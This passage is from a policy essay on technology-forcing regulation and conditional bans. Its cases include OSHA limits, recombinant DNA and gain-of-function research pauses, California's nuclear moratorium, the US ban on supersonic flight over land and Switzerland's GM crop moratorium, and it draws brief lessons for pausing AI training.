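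A regulator also has to be able to see that a forecast has failed and correct it before the damage is serious. New cars were dirtier than Congress wanted for a few more years because converters were late, and Californians kept buying petrol cars when batteries were delayed. Regulators could set overly ambitious limits in these cases without serious damage because the old technology was still available and its harm built up gradually.

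Companies search harder for a way to meet a limit if the first to succeed gains something. The stripping process improved the resin as well as making factories safer, so PVC producers had a reason to adopt it even without the law. Catalytic converters offered carmakers no such benefit, and the judges in 1973 saw that Ford could lose money by being early. A regulator can reduce this risk by deciding on any extension well before companies commit their factories to a technology, or by making companies that are late pay for the extra time.

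A regulator should also be able to move the deadline while keeping the rule. If the deadline can never move, the regulator may have to choose between shutting down an industry and abandoning the rule. The 1973 suspension set interim limits and required companies to start in one state, so nobody could stop work on converters. California's 1996 changes were riskier because, for five years, companies' only firm obligations were those in the agreements. Companies that expect every deadline to move have little reason to prepare for the next one.

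### The failures that people forget

Advocates of technology-forcing like to cite vinyl chloride and the catalytic converter. An obvious objection is that people remember rules that worked, while a limit that nobody met disappears into amendments and waivers. The Office of Technology Assessment did something to correct for this by comparing OSHA's forecasts for eight workplace rules with what happened. It could compare costs for most of them, including these five:

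| Rule and industry | Forecast cost | Actual cost | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Complied within 18 months, partly with a new process |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Replaced or rebuilt old machinery, which also raised output |
| Lead in smelters that recycle scrap, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million | Relied on respirators and hygiene, and mostly missed the limit |
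| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year | Probably somewhat more | Often went well below the limit |
| Formaldehyde in metal foundries, 1987 | $11 million a year | About $6 million a year | Switched to resins with less formaldehyde |

The lead rule clearly failed. OSHA cut the limit on airborne lead from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre and gave smelters five years, expecting them to rebuild their plants or adopt new ways of smelting. The one American smelter that used the most promising new process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process was still "on the horizon" in 1994. By then most plants had not met even the old limit. The actual cost was low mainly because the smelters had not done what the rule required, so a low cost does not prove that a rule succeeded.

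*Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), a review by Public Citizen, likewise found that agencies frequently overestimate the cost of their rules. Public Citizen was campaigning for regulation, but the Office of Technology Assessment, which was not, saw the same tendency. The Office explained that OSHA has to defend its estimates in court, so it assumes companies will use familiar equipment, such as better ventilation, and leaves out inventions it cannot prove will arrive.

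This is reasonable evidence that cost forecasts tend to be too high, but much weaker evidence that forcing usually produces new technology. Foundries, for example, could already buy low-formaldehyde resins when OSHA wrote the rule. Of the eight rules, those for vinyl chloride and lead most clearly depended on new technology, and only one of the two worked. Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) reports that patents on emission controls surged each time car standards tightened, but patents show only that companies were searching. The Office of Technology Assessment was surprised by how little anyone knew about what OSHA's rules had achieved.

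### A number that stands for safety

Even the lead rule specified exactly what smelters had to achieve. The limit in such a rule need not be a level known to be safe, and the 1 ppm limit for vinyl chloride was not. But less gas meant less risk, so a factory that cut its level from 40 ppm to 5 ppm had made its workers safer even though it still broke the rule.

Without such a number for frontier AI training, legislators could limit the computation in a training run, which they can count. But companies would then look for ways to get the same capability from less computation, and the resulting models could be just as dangerous. To force companies to invent safe training, legislators would need a measurement that improves only when the model becomes safer.

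## Research pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function work

A rule against altering viruses in dangerous ways has to describe the results it forbids, and somebody has to predict whether a given experiment would produce them. The dangerous virus does not exist until the experiment succeeds, so nobody can test it beforehand the way an inspector tests car exhaust or factory air.

Scientists and governments have paused recombinant DNA or gain-of-function research several times since 1974. One reading is that the pauses ended when officials had a procedure for approving experiments, even though nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. This reading fits gain-of-function research well but recombinant DNA research only in part.

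### A pause that scientists imposed on themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA that copies itself inside another. They called the result recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus with DNA that could multiply in *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment after colleagues pointed out that the virus caused tumours in hamsters and that the bacteria might escape.

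In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter on behalf of a National Academy of Sciences committee. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The voluntary pause would last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the recombinant molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted they had little data on whether the danger was real.

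About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They still had few data on the risks. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but that a few kinds of experiment were too dangerous for any containment then available. They were relying on the second half of the exit condition, adequate containment, which had been only partly met. Their plan called for weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and nobody had yet made any that were weak enough.

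The Asilomar recommendations served as interim rules until June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines. These set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practice (P1) to a sealed facility with airlocks and filtered air (P4), and three levels of biological containment. The required combination depended on where the DNA came from. DNA from primates needed stricter containment than DNA from fish, because a virus hidden in it was more likely to infect people. NIH still prohibited several kinds of experiment, including work with the genes for powerful toxins and the deliberate release of modified organisms.

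The middle level of biological containment required that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million survive under conditions like those outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent more than a year developing a strain that met this standard, and NIH certified it in 1976. This part of the problem had moved from *test missing* to *test known*, because a laboratory could count the survivors.

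### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The rules had let researchers back into the laboratory before anyone knew how dangerous the work was. Over the next three years, they found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which had been living in culture for half a century, usually disappeared from volunteers' guts within days of being swallowed. Specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and concluded that adding a foreign gene was very unlikely to make this strain cause an epidemic. In the same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, which make a bacterium less likely to produce a working animal protein by accident.

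Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH tested the original fear. Under P4 containment, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into E. coli K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Some forms of the purified DNA did, but they were far less infectious than the virus itself. Critics argued about how much these infections mattered.

NIH relaxed the guidelines in steps from the end of 1978. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only a local committee's approval, or none. The evidence of safety was good for E. coli K-12, the strain most laboratories used. It was much weaker for other hosts and had little bearing on experiments with organisms that already caused serious disease.

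Most of the people who made these decisions wanted to do the experiments. The organisers of Asilomar invited few outsiders and kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Ecologists, laboratory technicians and people who lived near the laboratories had almost no say. After Falmouth, some participants complained that the summary sent to NIH overstated their agreement. NIH was also writing rules for research it funded. The government added more outside members to NIH's advisory committee in late 1978, after the main choices had been made.

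In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to halt their riskier recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a panel of local residents to study the question. The council later extended the pause. The panel heard from both sides and decided early in 1977 that the work could go ahead with some extra safeguards. One city is limited evidence, but the residents did not simply reject the work, as many scientists had feared they would.

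The 1976 guidelines have been revised often and are still in force. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all research with biological hazards, including unmodified pathogens.

### Bird flu and the sixty days that became a year

The term "gain of function" entered public debate in 2011, when two teams with NIH funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely spreads from person to person, but the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that the virus was estimated to kill about 60 per cent of the people it infected, compared with about 1 per cent for COVID-19 in the United States.

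This danger differed from the one at Asilomar. Berg's colleagues feared that a harmless bacterium might become harmful by accident, and experiments could show that it probably wouldn't. The flu researchers were trying to make a virus spread more easily, so if they succeeded, the danger would be real and no later experiment could rule it out.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary halt to this work to give governments and the public time to discuss it. They set a fixed end date 60 days away, but the halt lasted a year. It covered laboratory work but not publication, and the two teams published their full methods before it ended.

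The researchers declared the halt over in January 2013, but told colleagues who worked in the United States or with US funding to wait until the US government had set its conditions. In February, the government released two documents with new policies for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins, Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The case for the experiments had changed little from a year earlier.

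### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 several accidents at government laboratories, none of which involved gain-of-function work, revived the argument. That October the White House paused federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy through a deliberative process.

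As part of that process, NIH commissioned a study of the risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. The study mainly estimated how much worse an outbreak would be if a modified strain escaped rather than a natural one. It could not reliably estimate how often strains escape, because laboratories had kept too few records of accidents and near misses. According to the Congressional Research Service, there is still no central collection of such records.

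The government's biosecurity advisers drew on the study to conclude in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight. They called this subset "gain-of-function research of concern", meaning work that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The study narrowed the range of research targeted by the pause, but it did not clear the kind of experiment that had started the dispute.

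In January 2017 the White House described the review a department would need before it could fund this work again. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, published its review framework that December, and the pause, which had lasted 38 months, ended. No other department set up such a review.

### Four projects in seven years

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that between 2018 and July 2025 NIH referred four projects to the department-level panel. The researchers changed three or removed parts to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by a separate, broader policy on research open to misuse.

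Four is very few, which could mean that such experiments are rare or that NIH did not refer enough of them. Researchers could also drop experiments that would have needed review, and nobody has published how often they did. The number is therefore weak evidence of how strict the system was. Critics assume it was lax. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that the panel let almost every project proceed unmodified, which doesn't match the outcomes GAO found.

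The critics' strongest evidence is a dispute about one experiment. An NIH grant to the EcoHealth Alliance paid for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers put the spike proteins of eight coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1. A spike protein helps a virus attach to the cells it infects. The modified viruses could infect human cells. Critics say that the 2014 pause should have covered this work and that the HHS panel should have reviewed it later. Others reply that WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly decided that neither rule applied. The two sides disagreed about how to classify the experiment even after seeing its results, and a reviewer has to classify an experiment before it is done.

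### A new policy, cancelled the day before it began

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a single policy for research open to misuse and for pathogens with "enhanced pandemic potential". Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, gave it an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. The policy also let funding agencies decide which projects needed the tougher review.

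Universities spent a year preparing for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump issued an order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The 2014 pause had ended because officials adopted a procedure, so a new administration could start another pause by rejecting that procedure, even though the science had not changed.

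NIH said in June that it would accept no requests for exceptions, but it first had to identify the projects to suspend. In July it suspended 40, and biosafety advocates were dismayed that the list included work on low-risk bacteria and fungi but almost none on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of the research, accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by not reporting their projects. NIH gave a partly similar account in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, saying that staff had shortened the list on their own judgement and that a senior official then made them submit the full one.

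The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts before losing his contract in August, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. The arguments he had heard were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The suspension continued past the deadline because that was the order's default.

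### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The US government had moved from lists of particular pathogens to a definition based on seven outcomes. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from the policy:

| Outcome | An experiment that might raise the question |
|---|---|
| Making the agent's effects more harmful | Adding a toxin gene to a bacterium |
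| Disrupting immunity or a vaccine | The 2001 mousepox experiment, which produced a strain that could defeat vaccination |
| Resisting treatment or evading detection | Growing a virus alongside a drug to see whether it becomes resistant |
| Becoming more stable or easier to spread | The H5N1 experiments in ferrets |
| Infecting new hosts or tissues | Adapting a human virus to mice so that they can be used to test vaccines |
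| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible | Altering a virus so that it weakens the immune systems of livestock |
| Recreating an extinct or eradicated agent | The reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus in 2005 |

An outcome triggers the ban only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or heavy losses in agricultural trade. A virus adapted to mice may be less dangerous to people, in which case the ban would not apply.

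The ban covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" an outcome. Research that "could potentially result in" one is classed only as "potential" dangerous research, and agencies may fund it after a review. Under the policy, an outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy doesn't specify how likely an outcome must be for the risk to be "substantial". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the line between the two categories is ambiguous.

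The distinction between intended and possible outcomes matters in ordinary drug research. Suppose a laboratory grows a dangerous flu virus alongside a new antiviral drug. If the aim is to produce a resistant strain, the government will not fund the experiment, because that is a listed outcome. If the aim is to measure how well the drug works, and resistance has a small chance of appearing, the experiment probably goes to review. If resistance then appears, the experiment may have produced a prohibited outcome, and the scientist has to stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or university that fails to recognise and report the result can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical treatments, but it doesn't specify how much benefit would outweigh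 a substantial risk.

### How the review works

The scientist first states in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the university analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding it, the scientist and committee also write a plan for reducing the risks. The agency sends everything to a single review body for the whole government, which should respond within 90 days. The body makes a recommendation, and the agency decides whether to fund the proposal.

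The policy calls this body "independent" and "third-party", but the funding agencies set it up and government officials can sit on it, so it is less independent than the name suggests. It is still an improvement on the 2017 system, in which the panel saw only what NIH chose to send. The new body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say that their work is not dangerous, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations.

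The risk plan must include whatever changes are needed to "ensure no DGOF research will be conducted", where DGOF means dangerous gain-of-function. Reviewers are therefore supposed to decide only whether an experiment falls outside the prohibited category. The policy contains no condition under which a prohibited experiment would become safe enough to allow. The White House must review the whole policy at least every four years but need not change it.

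Agency heads can request a faster review, within 30 days, if the benefits exceed the risks and the work is either critical to national security or necessary to respond to a declared emergency. The text does not explicitly allow agencies to fund prohibited research this way, but it does not clearly rule it out either. Nickels says officials were fighting over this question in 2025.

The prohibition applies only to federal funding. Universities that receive it must report similar work funded by others, but companies that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. According to the policy, stopping dangerous work there would require new legislation. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research, including software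 that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

### Mirror organisms

A footnote extends the first outcome to the creation of mirror organisms, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the other. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it could spread with few natural enemies. They recommended that nobody make one.

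This part of the ban requires little sacrifice, because no laboratory has to give up a working project and no patient is waiting for the result. But it covers only the finished organism. Building one would take many smaller steps, such as making mirror versions of the machinery that cells use to produce proteins, and some of these steps have ordinary medical uses. Reviewers will have to decide how close to a living cell a project may come.

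### The suspension that outlasted the policy

The suspension of 2025 continues under the new policy until the agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the review system. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that suspended projects will then go through the new process. The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. The policy sets the deadline for the guidance at 120 days in one place (17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (16 January 2027). Universities also have until January to set up their committees, and cannot send doubtful proposals to an agency before they have written their own procedures. A scientist could therefore wait about twenty months to learn that a suspended project is harmless.

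### Whether the research is worth the risk

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that broad definitions and heavy penalties will stop research the country needs to prepare for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in facilities and training to make the work safe (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

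Biosafety advocates had answered much of this before the policy came out. Better facilities reduce the risk of an accident, but they don't stop somebody else from copying a published method. The advocates would answer Doran's question by pointing to NIH's role in deciding which of its own projects deserved scrutiny. Ebright has also argued that an experiment is just as likely to cause a pandemic in an American laboratory as in a Chinese one, so restricting only foreign work would make little sense.

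The main disagreement is about benefits. GAO found general agreement that the research has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but the eight experts it interviewed split evenly on whether it had helped to produce treatments or vaccines for particular viruses. One sceptic pointed out that a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory may never arise in nature, so finding it does not show which vaccine to make.

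Scientists can also study some of the same questions more safely by working with weakened viruses, or by disabling a mutation to see whether the virus loses an ability. Defenders of gain-of-function research reply that only such experiments can prove that a natural virus is able to become a pandemic one. That is probably true, but this proof is a narrower benefit than preparing for pandemics in general. Even without it, governments could watch wild viruses for suspicious mutations and develop vaccines that work against whole families of flu.

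This evidence gives fairly strong support for restricting the most dangerous experiments, since their benefits are uncertain and they could cause a pandemic. It gives weaker support for the 2026 definition, because that may also scare scientists away from routine work on drug resistance.

### What ended each measure

| Measure | Exit condition as written | What ended or replaced it |
|---|---|---|
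| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate ways to prevent spread | Containment rules, agreed in 1975 and issued in 1976 |
| H5N1 halt, 2012 | 60 days | The researchers' own announcement after a year; American work waited for funding rules |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Adoption of a new policy after deliberation | The HHS review framework of December 2017 |
| Review framework, 2017 | None | The policy of 2026, after the 2024 one failed to take effect |
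| Review policy, 2024 | None | The order of May 2025, a day before it took effect |
| Suspension, 2025 | A new policy in operation | To end once agency guidance and the review system are in place |

None of the four pauses required anyone to show that the work was safe before it could resume. The 1974 letter came closest, but it offered containment as an alternative, and the scientists at Asilomar chose that. After the recombinant DNA pause, unlike the later ones, scientists were allowed to run experiments under strict containment, and NIH relaxed the rules because of the evidence these produced.

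Gain-of-function research has not produced evidence of that kind. None of the sources GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research, although one of its eight experts was convinced that COVID-19 had. More years of careful work might not produce the evidence either. Suppose laboratories had completed 200 project-years without an escape. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the escape rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent per project each year (3 ÷ 200, at 95 per cent confidence). That rate would be excellent for most industrial accidents, but it is not reassuring if one escape could kill millions of people.

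Gain-of-function research therefore belongs closer to *test missing* than its provisional place in the first section. A committee can judge whether an experiment is likely to produce a listed outcome, but it has no way to measure whether the danger is acceptable. Designers of a pause on AI training would face the same difficulty. In such cases it is reasonable to end a pause once a review procedure is in place, because otherwise the pause may never end.

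Officials could at least use the procedure to collect the evidence that was missing in 2016. NIH's draft biosafety policy (2026) would require laboratories to report every incident at the two highest containment levels, including possible exposures, and any release that could endanger the surrounding community. The current guidelines require such reports mainly for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA, and the draft would extend the requirement to natural pathogens. But it would apply only to institutions with NIH support, so accidents at many private laboratories would still go uncounted.

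## Bans that wait for a finding, a standard or an expiry date

Officials ended the government's pauses on gain-of-function research by adopting a review procedure. Three long-lived bans on other technologies each have a different kind of endpoint. California bans new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because nobody could say how loud a sonic boom people should have to accept. Switzerland's ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops has an expiry date, which parliament has moved five times.

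| Ban | What would end it | Who can end it | If nobody acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | Federal approval of a demonstrated disposal method | The state's Energy Commission, unless the legislature objects; the legislature can also repeal the law | The ban continues | In force |
| Civil supersonic flight over the United States, 1973 | No written condition | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or Congress | The ban continues | In force; the FAA has proposed a noise limit instead |
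| Growing GM crops in Switzerland, 2005 | An expiry date, now the end of 2030 | Parliament | The ban lapses | In force |

### California and the missing repository

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries with reactors plan to bury it deep underground. In 1976 the United States had no site for this. California's legislature passed its ban on new plants that June, days before voters rejected a stricter ballot measure that would also have restricted existing ones.

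The law exempts a few plants, including Diablo Canyon. Before any other plant can go ahead, the Energy Commission must find that the federal government has approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste", in the words of LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*. A waste repository does not have to be open for the commission to make this finding. The commission then reports to the legislature, which can reject the finding.

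Two utilities challenged the law because only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants. California replied that its concern was financial. If the waste had nowhere to go, a plant's storage pools might fill up and force it to close before it had paid for itself. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this explanation and unanimously upheld the ban. The result surprised many observers, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983). The justices said that a ban based on safety would have been invalid, but they declined to investigate the legislators' actual motives. As a result, a safer reactor would not satisfy the law's condition.

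Congress had meanwhile made the Department of Energy responsible for building a repository and told it to start collecting spent fuel by 1998. In 1987 Congress limited the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and Nevada fought the plan for decades. The department applied for a licence in 2008. Two years later the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress stopped funding the project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended its licensing hearing in 2011 and never finished it. Its staff later concluded that the design met most of the safety requirements, although the government still lacked the necessary rights to land and water.

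Politics is the main reason the finding has not been made. Finland has built a deep repository for its spent fuel, but California's law requires approval by the US government.

California left the federal government to produce the evidence, so a company that wanted to build a reactor there could do nothing to satisfy the condition. A maker of CFC inhalers could at least develop a new inhaler. Electricity customers across the country paid for the search for a waste disposal site through a fee on nuclear power, and most of the money, more than $40 billion with interest, remains unspent. Nevada benefited from the delay because it did not have to take the waste, and opponents of nuclear power in California got a ban they seldom had to defend. In 2011 campaigners proposed applying the same condition to existing plants, which would have closed them indefinitely, but the measure never reached the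 ballot.

### A speed limit in place of a noise limit

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which merge as they travel and reach the ground as a boom. Engineers often describe a boom by its overpressure, which is how much it raises the air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, produced a boom of about 2 psf.

In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the sonic booms. The government could not determine from the survey how many such people were too many.

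The FAA's ban, published in the Federal Register on 28 March 1973, prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, without special authorisation. Some commenters on the draft wanted the agency to limit the boom instead of speed. The FAA answered that it had no basis for choosing an acceptable overpressure, the rise in air pressure a boom causes. The companies that wanted such a limit had offered no evidence for a particular figure, or that overpressure was the right measure of annoyance. Pilots could also read their Mach number from an instrument but had no way of sensing their boom's effect on the ground.

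A speed limit was a good proxy for a limit on sonic booms because it was easy to follow and enforce, and it stopped almost every boom. But it also prohibited supersonic flights whose booms would not reach the ground, which the agency already thought might one day be possible.

The FAA put the burden of proof on the companies that wanted to fly and let them run tests in designated areas. One commenter objected that nobody would finance a small supersonic aircraft on those terms, because a company would have to pay for the design, prototype and tests before it could find out whether the boom was acceptable. The FAA replied that the company should weigh this risk against the potential market and not shift it to the public. This approach was fair to people on the ground, but it gave companies little reason to produce the evidence. The agency agreed that the rule should be reviewed as knowledge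 improved, but it set no date and did not say what a company would have to show.

Over the following decades, the agency's work on supersonic aircraft dealt largely with noise around airports. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) describes a 1990 proposal on airport noise, withdrawn in 1994, and policy statements in 1994 and 2008, but no proposal for a limit on sonic booms.

### What quieter flight has shown

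An aircraft can avoid a boom on the ground by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air nearer the ground, so a shock wave heading down bends until it turns back up. In NASA research flights, only a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise, reached the ground. Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique on 10 February 2025 under a special authorisation. The pilot has to stay below a maximum speed that changes with the wind and temperature along the route, so an airline would need good weather data and software to calculate it. Its flights would also be much slower than Concorde's.

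The other approach is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves do not merge. NASA built the X-59 to test this at Mach 1.4, aiming for a quiet thump. According to NASA (2026), the aircraft had made 25 flights by 21 August 2026 and flown much as the computer models predicted. But a chase plane had accompanied every flight, and its booms drowned out any noise from the X-59. NASA planned to measure the thumps in the following months and later to fly over towns and ask residents what they thought.

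Mach cutoff is therefore good evidence that the speed limit no longer matches the noise, but the X-59 had not yet provided evidence about how much noise people will tolerate.

### The 2025 order and the new limit

President Trump ordered the FAA on 6 June 2025 to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and adopt an interim noise standard (White House, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*). The repeal was due by 3 December, but the agency did not publish even a proposal until 2 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*).

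The proposal would replace the ban with a performance standard, letting civil aircraft exceed Mach 1 if their sonic booms stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot on the ground, about a twentieth of Concorde's. Operators could meet the limit by Mach cutoff or another method. They would have to show the FAA once that their method worked, but would not need permission for each flight.

The FAA still lacks the data to set a tolerable level, so it based the number on the point at which the boom had effectively disappeared. It used NASA's Mach cutoff measurements and a 1980 study of faint secondary booms from Concorde in New England. The limit is so strict that the agency hardly needs to know what people can tolerate, which it couldn't determine in 1973 either. No operator in 1973 could have shown that it would reliably meet such a limit.

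This solution favours one technology. If the X-59 works as intended but its thump exceeds 0.11 psf, an airliner built on the same principle would still be illegal over land. The FAA plans a second rule on acceptable noise during take-off, landing and supersonic cruise, and does not expect manufacturers to seek approval for new airliners under the first rule alone. It has announced that it aims to finish both rules by mid-2027. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air transport, does not expect its own standard for quiet booms before 2031.

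Congress may also require the change. A bill to allow supersonic flight when no sonic boom reaches the ground passed the House of Representatives in March 2026 and had cleared a Senate committee by July (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls' *Rep. Troy E. Nehls Applauds U.S. Senate Committee* (2026)).

The 1973 ban put the burden of proof on manufacturers, but taxpayers have paid for much of the research since. NASA's 2018 contract with Lockheed Martin to build the X-59, for example, was worth nearly $250 million. The ban gave people living under flight paths quiet and spared makers of ordinary airliners a faster competitor on domestic routes. It also spared the FAA a contentious decision about how many annoyed residents were acceptable.

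### Switzerland's expiry date

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on GM crops in November 2005. It stops farmers from growing them commercially but does not cover field trials or the sale of authorised GM food and animal feed, as the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* explains. Parliament has extended it to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and the end of 2030. If the moratorium lapsed, a company would still have to show that each crop was environmentally safe before farmers could grow it.

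The Swiss government used the first years of the moratorium to fund a national research programme, which spent about 12 million francs on some 30 projects covering effects on soil and insects, costs to farmers and public opinion. The programme's final report in 2012 found no evidence that the GM plants it had examined harmed health or the environment. It also found that the crops then available would bring Swiss farmers little financial benefit.

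Researchers at the University of Zurich tested wheat with an added gene for resistance to mildew, a fungal disease. In a greenhouse, the modified plants did much better than ordinary ones when the fungus was present. Outdoors, some of the modified lines still resisted mildew but yielded far less grain and caught more of another fungus, ergot. The trials showed that greenhouse results could mislead farmers, though they were not evidence that GM wheat is dangerous to eat. Vandals attacked the Zurich site in 2008, and security added about 78 cents to every euro spent on research.

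A few months after the report appeared, parliament extended the moratorium again. It could do so without contradicting the researchers, because the law did not say which finding would end the ban. Many supporters also wanted to protect small farms, keep GM and ordinary harvests apart and sell Swiss food as GM-free, and a safety study could not address those reasons. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reported that Simonetta Sommaruga, then the environment minister, told parliament in 2021 that GM-free farming was a competitive advantage. In *Switzerland extends moratorium*, VLOG, which represents the GM-free food sector in Germany, welcomed that year's vote as good news for the whole sector in Europe.

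The programme had studied plants with added genes, often from other species, but newer methods such as CRISPR can make a small change to a plant's own DNA that might also have arisen by ordinary breeding. In 2021 the lower house of parliament rejected proposals to exempt these methods. Parliament then asked the government for a risk-based approval system by mid-2024, but the work took longer than planned. A Senate committee proposed extending the moratorium by two years, partly because it feared a legal vacuum if the moratorium expired before the new system was ready (AgroPages). In June 2025 parliament chose a five-year extension.

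The ban would have lapsed if parliament had done nothing, but this default was weaker than it looks because letting the ban lapse without new rules seemed risky, and the government was late with the rules. An expiry date guarantees a vote, but nobody may have prepared an alternative to renewal by then.

Pressure for change now comes partly from abroad. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules that exempt some gene-edited plants from the EU's strict GM requirements, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026). The Swiss industry association scienceindustries responded the same day in *New breeding methods* (2026) that Switzerland "must not be left behind". The Swiss government had put a draft law on the new methods out for consultation in April 2025 and planned to send parliament a bill in early 2026.

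### Caution, or a rule nobody had to revisit

California's legislators were right that the waste might have nowhere to go. The San Onofre plant closed in 2013, and its spent fuel is still stored beside the Pacific. The federal government has paid reactor owners more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their fuel. But the economic argument that the Supreme Court accepted has weakened. Since the 1980s, plants have moved older fuel from their pools into steel and concrete casks, so a full pool no longer forces a reactor to close. The law does not require the legislature to consider this change.

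Wisconsin repealed a similar condition in 2016, although the country still had no repository. Kentucky changed its law in 2017 to require a storage plan instead of permanent disposal. *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, calls for California to repeal its ban too.

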